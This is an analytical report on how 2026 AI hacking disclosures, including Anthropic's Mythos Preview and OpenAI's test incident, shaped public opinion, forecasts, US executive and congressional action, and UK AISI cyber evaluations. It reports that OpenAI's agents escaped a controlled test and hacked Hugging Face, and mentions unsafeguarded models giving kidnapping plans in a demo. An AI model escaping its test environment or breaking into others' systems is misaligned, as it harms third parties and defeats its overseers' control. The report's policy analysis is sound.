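Two events in 2026 gave the public unusually vivid evidence of AI's hacking ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. To measure how each event affected opinion, a pollster would need to ask the same question in March, in late April or May, and in the autumn. None of the published results below covers all three periods.

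Quinnipiac University has the best-dated series, asking whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. The Quinnipiac University Poll's trend tables (2026) give results from April 2025 and 30 March 2026, eight days before the Mythos announcement. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the question in September. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March whether AI has a negative effect on society, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives their two latest figures.

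| Series and answer | Before 7 April 2026 | Between April and July | After the July disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | – | 53% (September) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | – |
| Reuters/Ipsos: negative effect on society | – | – | 36% (August), 39% (September) |

The largest rise in the table came before Mythos. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people in Quinnipiac's polls who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points. The share without an opinion fell by seven points, so much of the rise may have come from people forming an opinion for the first time. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, so people may have been more worried about jobs than about hacking.

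Over the following six months, which included both Mythos and the OpenAI incident, the share who expected more harm fell from 55% to 53%. This does not show that the disclosures had no effect. If concern jumped in April and returned to normal by September, polls in March and September would both miss the jump. Sampling error could also hide a small lasting effect, since a change between two polls of 1,000 people has to exceed about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series is below that threshold, even though September's figure was the highest since the question was first asked in March.

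Other events could have pushed opinion the other way. Suppose the hacking news raised concern by five points while people's growing use of AI at work lowered it by five. The poll would show no change, and researchers could detect the effect of the news only by comparing the results with those of a control group that missed it.

People's behaviour is no easier to interpret. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March and about as many in June and July. The share it counted as non-users of AI rose from 16% to 21%. The news about Mythos may have put some people off, but the rise may also reflect students having less homework to do with a chatbot during the summer holidays.

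A stable average can also hide groups moving in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 47% to 55% in the year to June 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 52% to 47%. The national figure rose by two points.

### Forecasters who answered the same question twice

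A panel avoids some of these problems because it follows the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of AI specialists, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Panel members forecast how important AI would be by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Their scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

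| Group | Average forecast, 2025 | Average forecast, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved furthest and ended up close to the experts. The public started lowest and hardly moved, so the gap between the public and the other two groups grew.

Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much. Two surveys of different people would have shown only the small net rise. Some of the individual change is probably noise, because someone who spreads probabilities over several levels won't spread them the same way nine months later, even if nothing has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute could estimate the noise by asking some participants the same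 question twice within a week or two.

The participants also made forecasts that researchers could check much sooner. They estimated the length of the longest software task that an AI model could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, a stricter threshold than METR's usual 50%. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

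On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Anthropic had announced the model before the survey began, so the forecasters knew it existed, but they underestimated how soon a score like that would appear.

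The experts forecast little more than one doubling in about eight months. AISI calculated from METR's results that the length of task was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would have doubled twice in the same period and reached about 6 hours. Either the experts expected progress to slow down or they hadn't worked out what the trend implied. They also predicted that there wouldn't be an even chance of a model doing eight-hour tasks at 80% success until 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. If the 4.2-month trend continued from the Mythos result, models would reach eight hours before the end of 2026, though slower progress can follow a result above the trend.

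This matters for repeated reporting because the panelists think about AI's progress more often than almost any legislator does. They answer questions about AI every month, and the specialists among them follow the field for a living, yet the year's results nearly overtook their forecasts within three weeks. However, answering monthly questions doesn't necessarily keep them informed of new results. An institute could send them each new METR score with their own previous forecast, which would give them a chance to notice that they kept guessing too low. To test whether this helps, the institute would have to send the scores to only a random half of the panel.

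### Does Congress follow the public's attention?

If public opinion influences legislators, a disclosure could reach them indirectly, by getting voters to talk about AI. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for this influence in 4.9 million Twitter messages about AI from the public, 1,477 from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used time-series models to test whether the amount of public discussion helps predict how much Congress will discuss AI later, after accounting for how much Congress was already discussing it.

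Of the relationships Schiff tested between public, press and congressional attention, the strongest was that public attention predicted congressional attention. This held only for AI in general and its role in the economy. Congress didn't noticeably follow when the public talked about ethical and social problems, which was surprising given how often governments and companies say the public should have a say in AI ethics.

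There are reasons to be careful with both findings. Members of Congress posted only 413 messages about ethics in three years, so a weak relationship would be hard to detect. People who post about AI on Twitter are unlike the average voter. Schiff also warns that his methods give only limited evidence of cause. An event might prompt both groups to post, with Congress posting later. He cites a study of 100 policy topics by Barberá and colleagues (2019), which found that the general public didn't lead Congress's priorities. AI may have been an exception, or his result may not hold up.

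The study also measured only salience. A senator who posts about Mythos because her constituents are posting about it may or may not have learned anything, and she may stop posting the following week while still believing what she wrote.

### Before the parties took sides

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Schiff and two colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, before most of this happened, to ask what they thought of AI. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%, and Republicans were slightly overrepresented. The researchers also studied how legislatures in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois had passed laws on AI.

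They found broad support in both parties at the time, even for fairly controversial kinds of regulation. Neither party had an established position on AI. Legislators listened to academics whom both sides considered neutral, and a bill's supporters could present it as part of whichever policy area was least divisive. A bill about algorithms could be about insurance prices in one state and criminal justice in another, and the second is much more likely to divide the parties. The researchers argue that this cooperation became harder as AI got tied to subjects the parties already disputed, lobbyists became better organized, and proposals moved from study groups to binding rules.

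Legislators were surveyed only once, so the evidence for this change comes from the case studies and later events. A second survey would be fairly cheap, but with 129 responses each time, it could reliably detect only large changes. It would probably detect a rise of 18 points, like the one among local officials, but a rise of seven points could easily be due to chance.

The public has already divided politically on at least one question about AI. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, those shares were 61% and 44%. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Among local officials,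 the gap between the parties on regulation, a different question, narrowed from 32 points in 2022 to 16 in 2023.

If legislators divide in the same way, a disclosure in 2027 will have a different audience from one in 2021. Danish councillors read a simple table well when its labels were neutral and much worse when it contradicted their politics. A legislator with no position on AI in 2021 could have taken a hacking test at face value, but once her party has told voters that the danger is exaggerated, she has a reason to look for faults in the test.

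## What US officials said and did after single disclosures in 2026

Surveys show what people say they think, but governments also leave a record of meetings, speeches, orders and budgets. There is a long record of this kind from after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, though some parts of it deserve more trust than others. Newspaper reports that an official was alarmed may rest on anonymous sources. A public statement commits the official to little, while a signed order at least gives somebody a task. Assigning money and staff is the best sign of commitment, because the government can't then use them for anything else.

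### April and May: from a bank meeting to talk of licences

On 20 March, 18 days before the 7 April announcement, the White House published proposals for AI legislation that would largely leave companies alone so that they could outpace Chinese rivals, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026). But it also proposed that agencies should have the "technical capacity" to understand what advanced models can do. The administration therefore already accepted some government testing, so a real change after the announcement would mean making tests compulsory or putting much more effort into them.

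By GZERO Media's count, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, responded within three days by calling finance leaders to a meeting about the threat to banks. On 17 April the administration met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and afterwards took a far friendlier tone towards the company. This change is poor evidence of what officials believed about Mythos. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models, and the White House may have wanted better relations in order to get access to Mythos.

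Vice-President JD Vance's reaction comes closest to showing how a briefing affected one official. Gokmen (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that a White House briefing heightened Vance's concerns about AI, and that he was "alarmed" during a call in April with the heads of leading AI companies. He warned them that models like Mythos could enable cyberattacks that local governments were unprepared for, and said, "We all need to work together on this." This is a second-hand account of a private call, and nobody published a measurement of Vance's beliefs before the briefing.

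Officials also asked Anthropic to pause plans to give more operators of critical infrastructure access to Mythos, and put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge of the response. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, to help manage CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

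By early May the administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. Goldman's *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026) reports that on 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that the White House was studying a process in which companies would release future models only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The FDA can keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. A similar rule for AI would amount to a compulsory licence, nearly the opposite of the March proposals.

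Mythos was not the only reason for these plans. One of Axios' sources said that work on the testing plan had begun before the model came out. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced agreements in May to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In January, Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand the centre.

CAISI, the office best placed to test Mythos, was changing its leadership in the weeks when the vice-president was reportedly most alarmed. The administration dismissed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment, because officials said they hadn't been told about the appointment. It replaced him with Chris Fall at the end of April.

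### June: a voluntary order and a short-lived ban

The White House planned a 21 May signing ceremony for an executive order, with technology executives present, but cancelled it at the last minute. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the delay to concerns from the president and his advisers and to industry opposition. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June.

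The order sets up a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials are to develop a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, although much of the government's technical expertise is in departments with only a consulting role.

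A leaked draft had allowed 90 days of access rather than 30. An independent evaluation often takes 20 or more business days, and 30 calendar days include about 21, so the government would have time for one evaluation but little time to repeat it or investigate a surprising result.

Cutting the period from 90 days to 30 weakened the order, but the draft was already voluntary. Hassett's licensing idea had disappeared from the policy before the cut, after resistance from the industry and from other parts of the White House. CSIS concludes that concern about Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach of the administration". The order's first line attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

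The government acted far more forcefully ten days later, on 12 June, when it banned anyone who was not a US national from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It did so through export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended access for everyone a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

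On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide the next day. The ban had lasted 18 days. Chatham House calls the policy volatile, but also argues that the government was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had indicated it wouldn't.

The ban suggests that officials took the models' abilities seriously, since they would have little reason to keep a harmless model from foreigners. It could also have continued the government's quarrel with Anthropic. But OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models in June, reportedly at the government's request, which makes the quarrel less likely to be the whole explanation.

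Brazilian mayors who adopted reminder letters after one session could leave the policy running even if they forgot the research. But US officials withdrew the June ban long before they had time to forget why they imposed it, so we can't infer much from the withdrawal about whether they still believed the models were dangerous.

### August: a framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials met the June order's 1 August deadline for the testing framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The companies the framework was meant for, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, hadn't seen the details before the White House called them to a briefing. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

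The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

An opinion piece in Semafor, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, argues that early access is useful mainly because it gives the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private. But according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, the government is also keeping secret the criteria for the tests, which companies they cover and which partners get early access. The article accepts that some details should stay classified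 but argues that there is no good reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

CAISI's public reports on how safely AI systems performed also stopped, and in August Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November).

Under these decisions, a small group of officials now sees test results for each powerful new model before its release, if companies cooperate. This resembles repeated reporting, and those officials can compare one model with the next if the classified test stays the same. The decisions also deprived legislators, state officials and the public of a source of regular results, so one-off disclosures from companies and news of accidents now matter more to them.

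### September to December: self-policing

On 12 September Amodei called for companies to develop AI more slowly, and several other industry leaders agreed. Trump replied two days later by asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

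That remark doesn't show that Trump had stopped believing, or had ever doubted, that Mythos could hack. Someone can think a model is very good at finding software flaws and still consider human extinction far-fetched. We would need an earlier statement from him about the same claim to count the remark as evidence that the April disclosure's effect on him had faded.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models, teams to run those controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report. The same day, he signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He prefers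 the term "super intelligence".

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Both had reacted to Mythos in April and were still working on AI six months later. Their jobs may explain this as well as their beliefs do, since a vice-president and a treasury secretary would probably sit on such a body whatever they believed.

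The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It still told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The testing centre changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Fall had resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, so the increase Congress approved in January seems to be the last.

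In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. By November, people at the centre were reporting informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed the accord. They agreed that the companies would set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The task force also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread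 threat". Eight months after Mythos, officials were still assessing what AI could do, though by then they were assessing a different discovery.

| Period | Reported alarm | Public statements | Formal acts | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Vance alarmed after a briefing | A friendlier tone towards Anthropic | – | Cairncross leads the response |
| May | Worry among security officials | Hassett compares models to drugs | Testing agreements with three companies | New CAISI director |
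| June | – | Order opens with a warning against regulation | Voluntary testing order; ban on foreign access, lifted after 18 days | Treasury told to set up a clearinghouse |
| August | – | White House declines to discuss publication | Testing framework finished | – |
| September and October | – | Trump calls doomsday claims a "hoax" | Voluntary accord; Super Intelligence Force | Plan to move three CAISSI officials |
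| November and December | – | No immediate threat from cryptography discoveries | Dates for the accord's controls | CAISSI still at $10 million, without a permanent director |

Most reports of alarm date from April and May, while formal actions continue into December. The difference may be partly due to news coverage, since a vice-president could stay worried for months without anyone reporting it again.

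### Lasting change or brief alarm

The record supports two very different accounts. In the first, Mythos permanently changed how officials think about AI, but they still disliked regulation, so they responded with secrecy and voluntary tests. An administration that had wanted to leave companies alone wrote a classified test, finished its framework on time, restricted exports of a model and brought its testers closer to the White House. Officials would have had little reason to do all this if they thought Anthropic had exaggerated.

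In the other account, officials were frightened for a few weeks, and then competition with China and pressure from companies mattered more. The idea of a licence disappeared within a month, access fell from 90 days to 30, and the export ban lasted less than three weeks. By autumn the president was asking the industry for "tremendous self-policing" but hadn't said how the government would check it.

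CSIS favours the second account and Chatham House is closer to the first, but Chatham House had also seen the export ban, while CSIS's analysts were assessing only the voluntary order. Neither article covers the framework or the accord.

The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about what officials believe AI can do and the second is mostly about what they want the government to do about it. Competition with China can weaken the link between these. An official who learns that a model can find flaws in important software may want stricter controls on it, but she may also conclude that America must not let China build a better one, and oppose anything that slows American companies down. Both reasons become stronger as her belief in the model's power grows.

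How cautious she thinks America can be then depends on how far behind China is. In April Chinese language models lagged American ones by about seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by GZERO Media. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that America could safely hold back its models only while such a gap lasted. If officials came to think the gap was closing, they could drop a plan for licences without having changed their minds about Mythos.

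The record is stronger evidence of a lasting change in what officials do than in how far they are willing to regulate. The early-access scheme still exists, but nothing as drastic as a licence has returned. Spending is the weakest part of the case for lasting change, because officials who had come to see AI hacking as one of the main threats to the country would probably spend more on the civilian centre that tests for it. However, intelligence agencies may be spending more in secret, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos.

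Because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know how many models companies have submitted, how long the tests took, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. They also can't tell whether officials use it every month, which would be evidence of lasting change, or whether nobody has used it since August, which would make it look symbolic.

### What else could have caused the response

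Even knowing exactly what officials believed in December wouldn't show what Mythos had caused, because other events could also have influenced them. OpenAI released a model with similar hacking abilities soon after the announcement, and the UK's AI Security Institute published its own tests of Mythos that spring. Anthropic had newer models by June. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

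Each event could have renewed the effect of the April disclosure or replaced it. The Associated Press places Trump's series of policy changes in the autumn after the researcher's resignation and doesn't mention Mythos as a cause. Voters' growing dislike of AI and data centres gave politicians another reason to act, one that didn't depend on new test results.

Officials' reactions are easiest to attribute to the Mythos announcement in roughly the first two weeks after 7 April, and the link weakens with time. Within days, Bessent and Powell called the bank meeting about Mythos. The June order is still fairly closely connected, because CSIS traces it to Mythos, but officials may have been preparing one of its components before April. Drafts from before the announcement, if any exist, would help show what officials added because of it.

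A comparison group would help more, but there isn't one, because every senior official in Washington heard about Mythos, as did their counterparts abroad. The closest substitute would be comparing officials whose agencies could test the model themselves with those who only heard about it. But agencies with access probably cared more about hacking from the start, so any difference between the two groups could have existed before the disclosure.

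Officials also make statements for reasons other than reporting what they believe. Hassett was presenting the White House's plans on television. Trump was rejecting demands for regulation seven weeks before midterm elections. The people who described Vance's alarm to a newspaper may have wanted to make stricter rules more likely. They may all have been sincere, but an official might have answered an anonymous survey differently in the same week.

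Personnel changed as well as opinions. David Sacks, a critic of regulation, and Sriram Krishnan, who were Trump's leading AI advisers at the start of his term, both stepped down during the year. Powell was no longer chair of the Federal Reserve by June. An administration's position may therefore shift because an official learned something, or because someone who had always disagreed took over the job.

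### What frightened members of Congress

In April, some members of the House Homeland Security Committee met behind closed doors to try AI models that had no safeguards. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste*, a Romanian article based on Politico's reporting, gives their reactions. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chairman, said he had asked a model how someone might kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Two other Republicans also reacted. Gabe Evans said such models answered even the most dangerous questions, and August Pfluger found it very frightening because he thought AI should have clear limits.

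The session showed what models would say, but it didn't test whether their plans would work. A quick, confident answer to a question about one's own kidnapping is alarming even if the plan is bad, and people remember that kind of story. On 26 June, about two months later, Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) described a prominent House Republican who had been "scared" by a demonstration that included instructions for kidnapping a lawmaker. If this was the April session, the story was still circulating after the initial coverage had ended, but the article calls the demonstration "recent" and may refer to another one.

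On 4 June the same committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on the subject. Its Republican chair, Andy Ogles, opened by warning that the government "cannot be the last to understand" what such models can do, according to Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. He welcomed the president's order of two days earlier and promised to watch how CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, carried out its part.

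Ogles's speech is a public sign of continued attention, but it can't be attributed to a single disclosure. He said the committee had been holding roundtables, hearings and briefings with AI companies for months, and the president, a member of his own party, had issued an order that he had reason to support. He also spent part of the hearing on the spread of Chinese AI models, which suggests he saw the hacking threat partly as a contest with China.

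A House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable in April covered a much wider range of worries. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to the Associated Press. Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on his constituents. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was more enthusiastic. He called one company's automated factories "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen" and later asked how districts could attract AI firms.

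Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards, according to the Associated Press. His worry was about Congress rather than AI, so a better test report would not have eased it.

Few of these remarks reveal a belief that a later survey could check. Crane asked a question, Min made a prediction about politics, and Burlison praised factories. Many members brought up Anthropic's announcement, so it had clearly caught their attention, but the roundtable doesn't show what they thought Mythos could do.

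### The September stalemate

Incidents seem to have prompted more bills than demonstrations did. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut down advanced systems. It would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). As the title suggests, the sponsors were responding to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

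Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July. It would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September, members of both parties announced a bill on tracking AI agents. The bill cited the Hugging Face attack.

On 15 September ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. In their letter, they cited incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and warned that Congress "may not receive another warning shot", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They also objected to relying on companies' "self-selected public reporting". OpenAI had taken about a week to learn that its own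 model had hacked Hugging Face.

None of the members quoted above from the April demonstration and roundtable signed the letter. This is only weak evidence that their concern had faded, because the ten signatories make up about 2% of the House, and a random group of eleven members would include no signatory about three times in four. Some of the April speakers may never have seen the letter, or may have preferred another bill.

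Obernolte and Lieu, who did sign, had led a House task force that published a report on AI in 2024. They already knew the subject, so the summer's incidents may have changed their beliefs less than they changed the chance of passing a bill. A policymaker new to AI may be more shocked by a demonstration but less able to act on it, because she has no bill ready.

Even a determined member of Congress needs the leadership's help. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that companies should slow down by themselves if they wanted to, and that they "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." He warned that America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, had demanded "decisive congressional action immediately" the day before. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), an NPR report, adds that Democrats seemed willing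 to wait until January, when they expected to control at least one chamber.

The parties were also divided among themselves over whether a federal law should override state laws on AI. AI evaluations could not settle that dispute because it concerns who should regulate. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). He instead cancelled the last day of votes, and members left until after the midterm elections.

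Senators also made little progress. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had been working on a bill, but bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A day earlier, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election concerned the electricity costs of data centres. People see rising electricity costs in their bills every month, which may help explain why legislators stayed interested in the issue.

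Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". By that standard, neither Mythos nor a real attack by AI agents had been enough. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked whether Congress had fixed election security or balanced a budget. If legislators fail to act on subjects they have understood for decades, their inaction on AI is weak evidence of whether they believed the tests.

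Lawmakers' ignorance also played some part. Scripps News reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that many still didn't fully understand AI or the threats it might pose, and that they expected more briefings from AI companies within days. Congress also has its own source of information, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes and released a report on AI on 18 November. Its investigations usually take many months, so they are better suited to assessing how agencies perform than what the newest model can do.

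When members returned to the subject in December, they again spoke mostly about incidents. The journalist Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats signalled they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules because AI agents had carried out hacks during tests. Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing the laws it already had. Neither side's argument depends on denying that the hacks happened. They disagree about the remedy, and another demonstration of what AI can do probably wouldn't change that.

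## Regular reporting to governments

CAISI's public reports stopped in 2026, but its British counterpart, AISI, kept publishing. In December 2025, AISI released its *Frontier AI Trends Report* for governments, industry and the public, and promised further editions. By late October 2026, the list of posts on its website did not include a second edition. An earlier series also seems to have lapsed, since the *Fourth progress report* appeared in May 2024 and the list has no fifth.

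Officials got about 40 separate posts from AISI between February and late October, roughly one a week, on subjects from synthetic voices to protein models. Only a few updated an earlier figure, so anyone following AI's hacking ability had to find those among the rest.

One of them, in May, disclosed that AISI had revised the trends report's estimate of how quickly the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles, from eight months to 4.7 months, in February. At the new rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the old rate. An official who waited for the report's next edition would still be planning for the slower rate.

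### One attack, tested in April and again in May

AISI's two tests of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones come closer to real repeated reporting. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 in May. These results don't establish that the model had become twice as good, because if the two versions were equally able, and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

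Other results in the May post make it more likely that the improvement was real. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute concluded that its estimates can change noticeably between versions of the same model, even without a new release.

An official who saw only the April result could not have known this, and might have treated three in ten as a fixed property of Mythos rather than the result for one version on one date. A rule that required testing only before a model's first release would not have covered the newer version.

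The May post also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the first version of Mythos. At least two companies now had models that could carry out the attack, so officials could no longer hope to contain the danger by dealing with Anthropic alone, as they could have in April.

However, two results a few weeks apart are weak evidence of the rate of progress. Ines Varga, the fictional infrastructure official, would be wrong to expect nine in ten by June. If she thought the two versions might be equally good, her best guess for each would be 9 in 20.

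Governments that restrict access to a powerful model need to know how long a freely downloadable one will take to catch up, and AISI has also estimated this delay repeatedly. For hacking ability, it put the delay at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and at 4 to 7 months in 2026. Officials could have learned the approximate delay from a single estimate, but they needed repeated estimates to see that it was shrinking.

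### When a test becomes too easy

Testers have to keep a test the same to compare results over time, but it eventually becomes too easy. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each of its shorter hacking tasks so that scores from different years are comparable, although this understates what models can do. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks every time by May. Without it, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a task length.

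AISI therefore built harder tests. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

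| Published | Test | Result | Earlier result on the same measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Length of hacking tasks | Doubling about every 8 months | None published |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | Other models, none of which finished |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 | April |
| May 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | Doubling every 4.7 months, as estimated in February | December 2025 |
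| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol, none | None |

Varga can't put 3 of 10 and 12 of 12 on one chart, because the second test is harder and the models are different. AISI could make such results comparable by running an old model on each new network. The GPT-5.6 Sol result partly does this by showing that a model from earlier in the year failed on Zero Energy. But the December results don't include Mythos, the model that alarmed Washington in April, so they don't show whether it would have broken into the harder network.

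The new test's results also need as many qualifications as the old one's. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching, and that a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI nonetheless described its results as a lower bound, because more computing power or human help might improve them.

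Judging by the headlines, readers may not remember any of that. Engadget's headline put GPT-6.2 Astra's time at five hours, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported just over five. That was the fastest run, and the median run took 15.4 hours. Regular reports don't prevent this kind of error if each one gives journalists a new record to quote.

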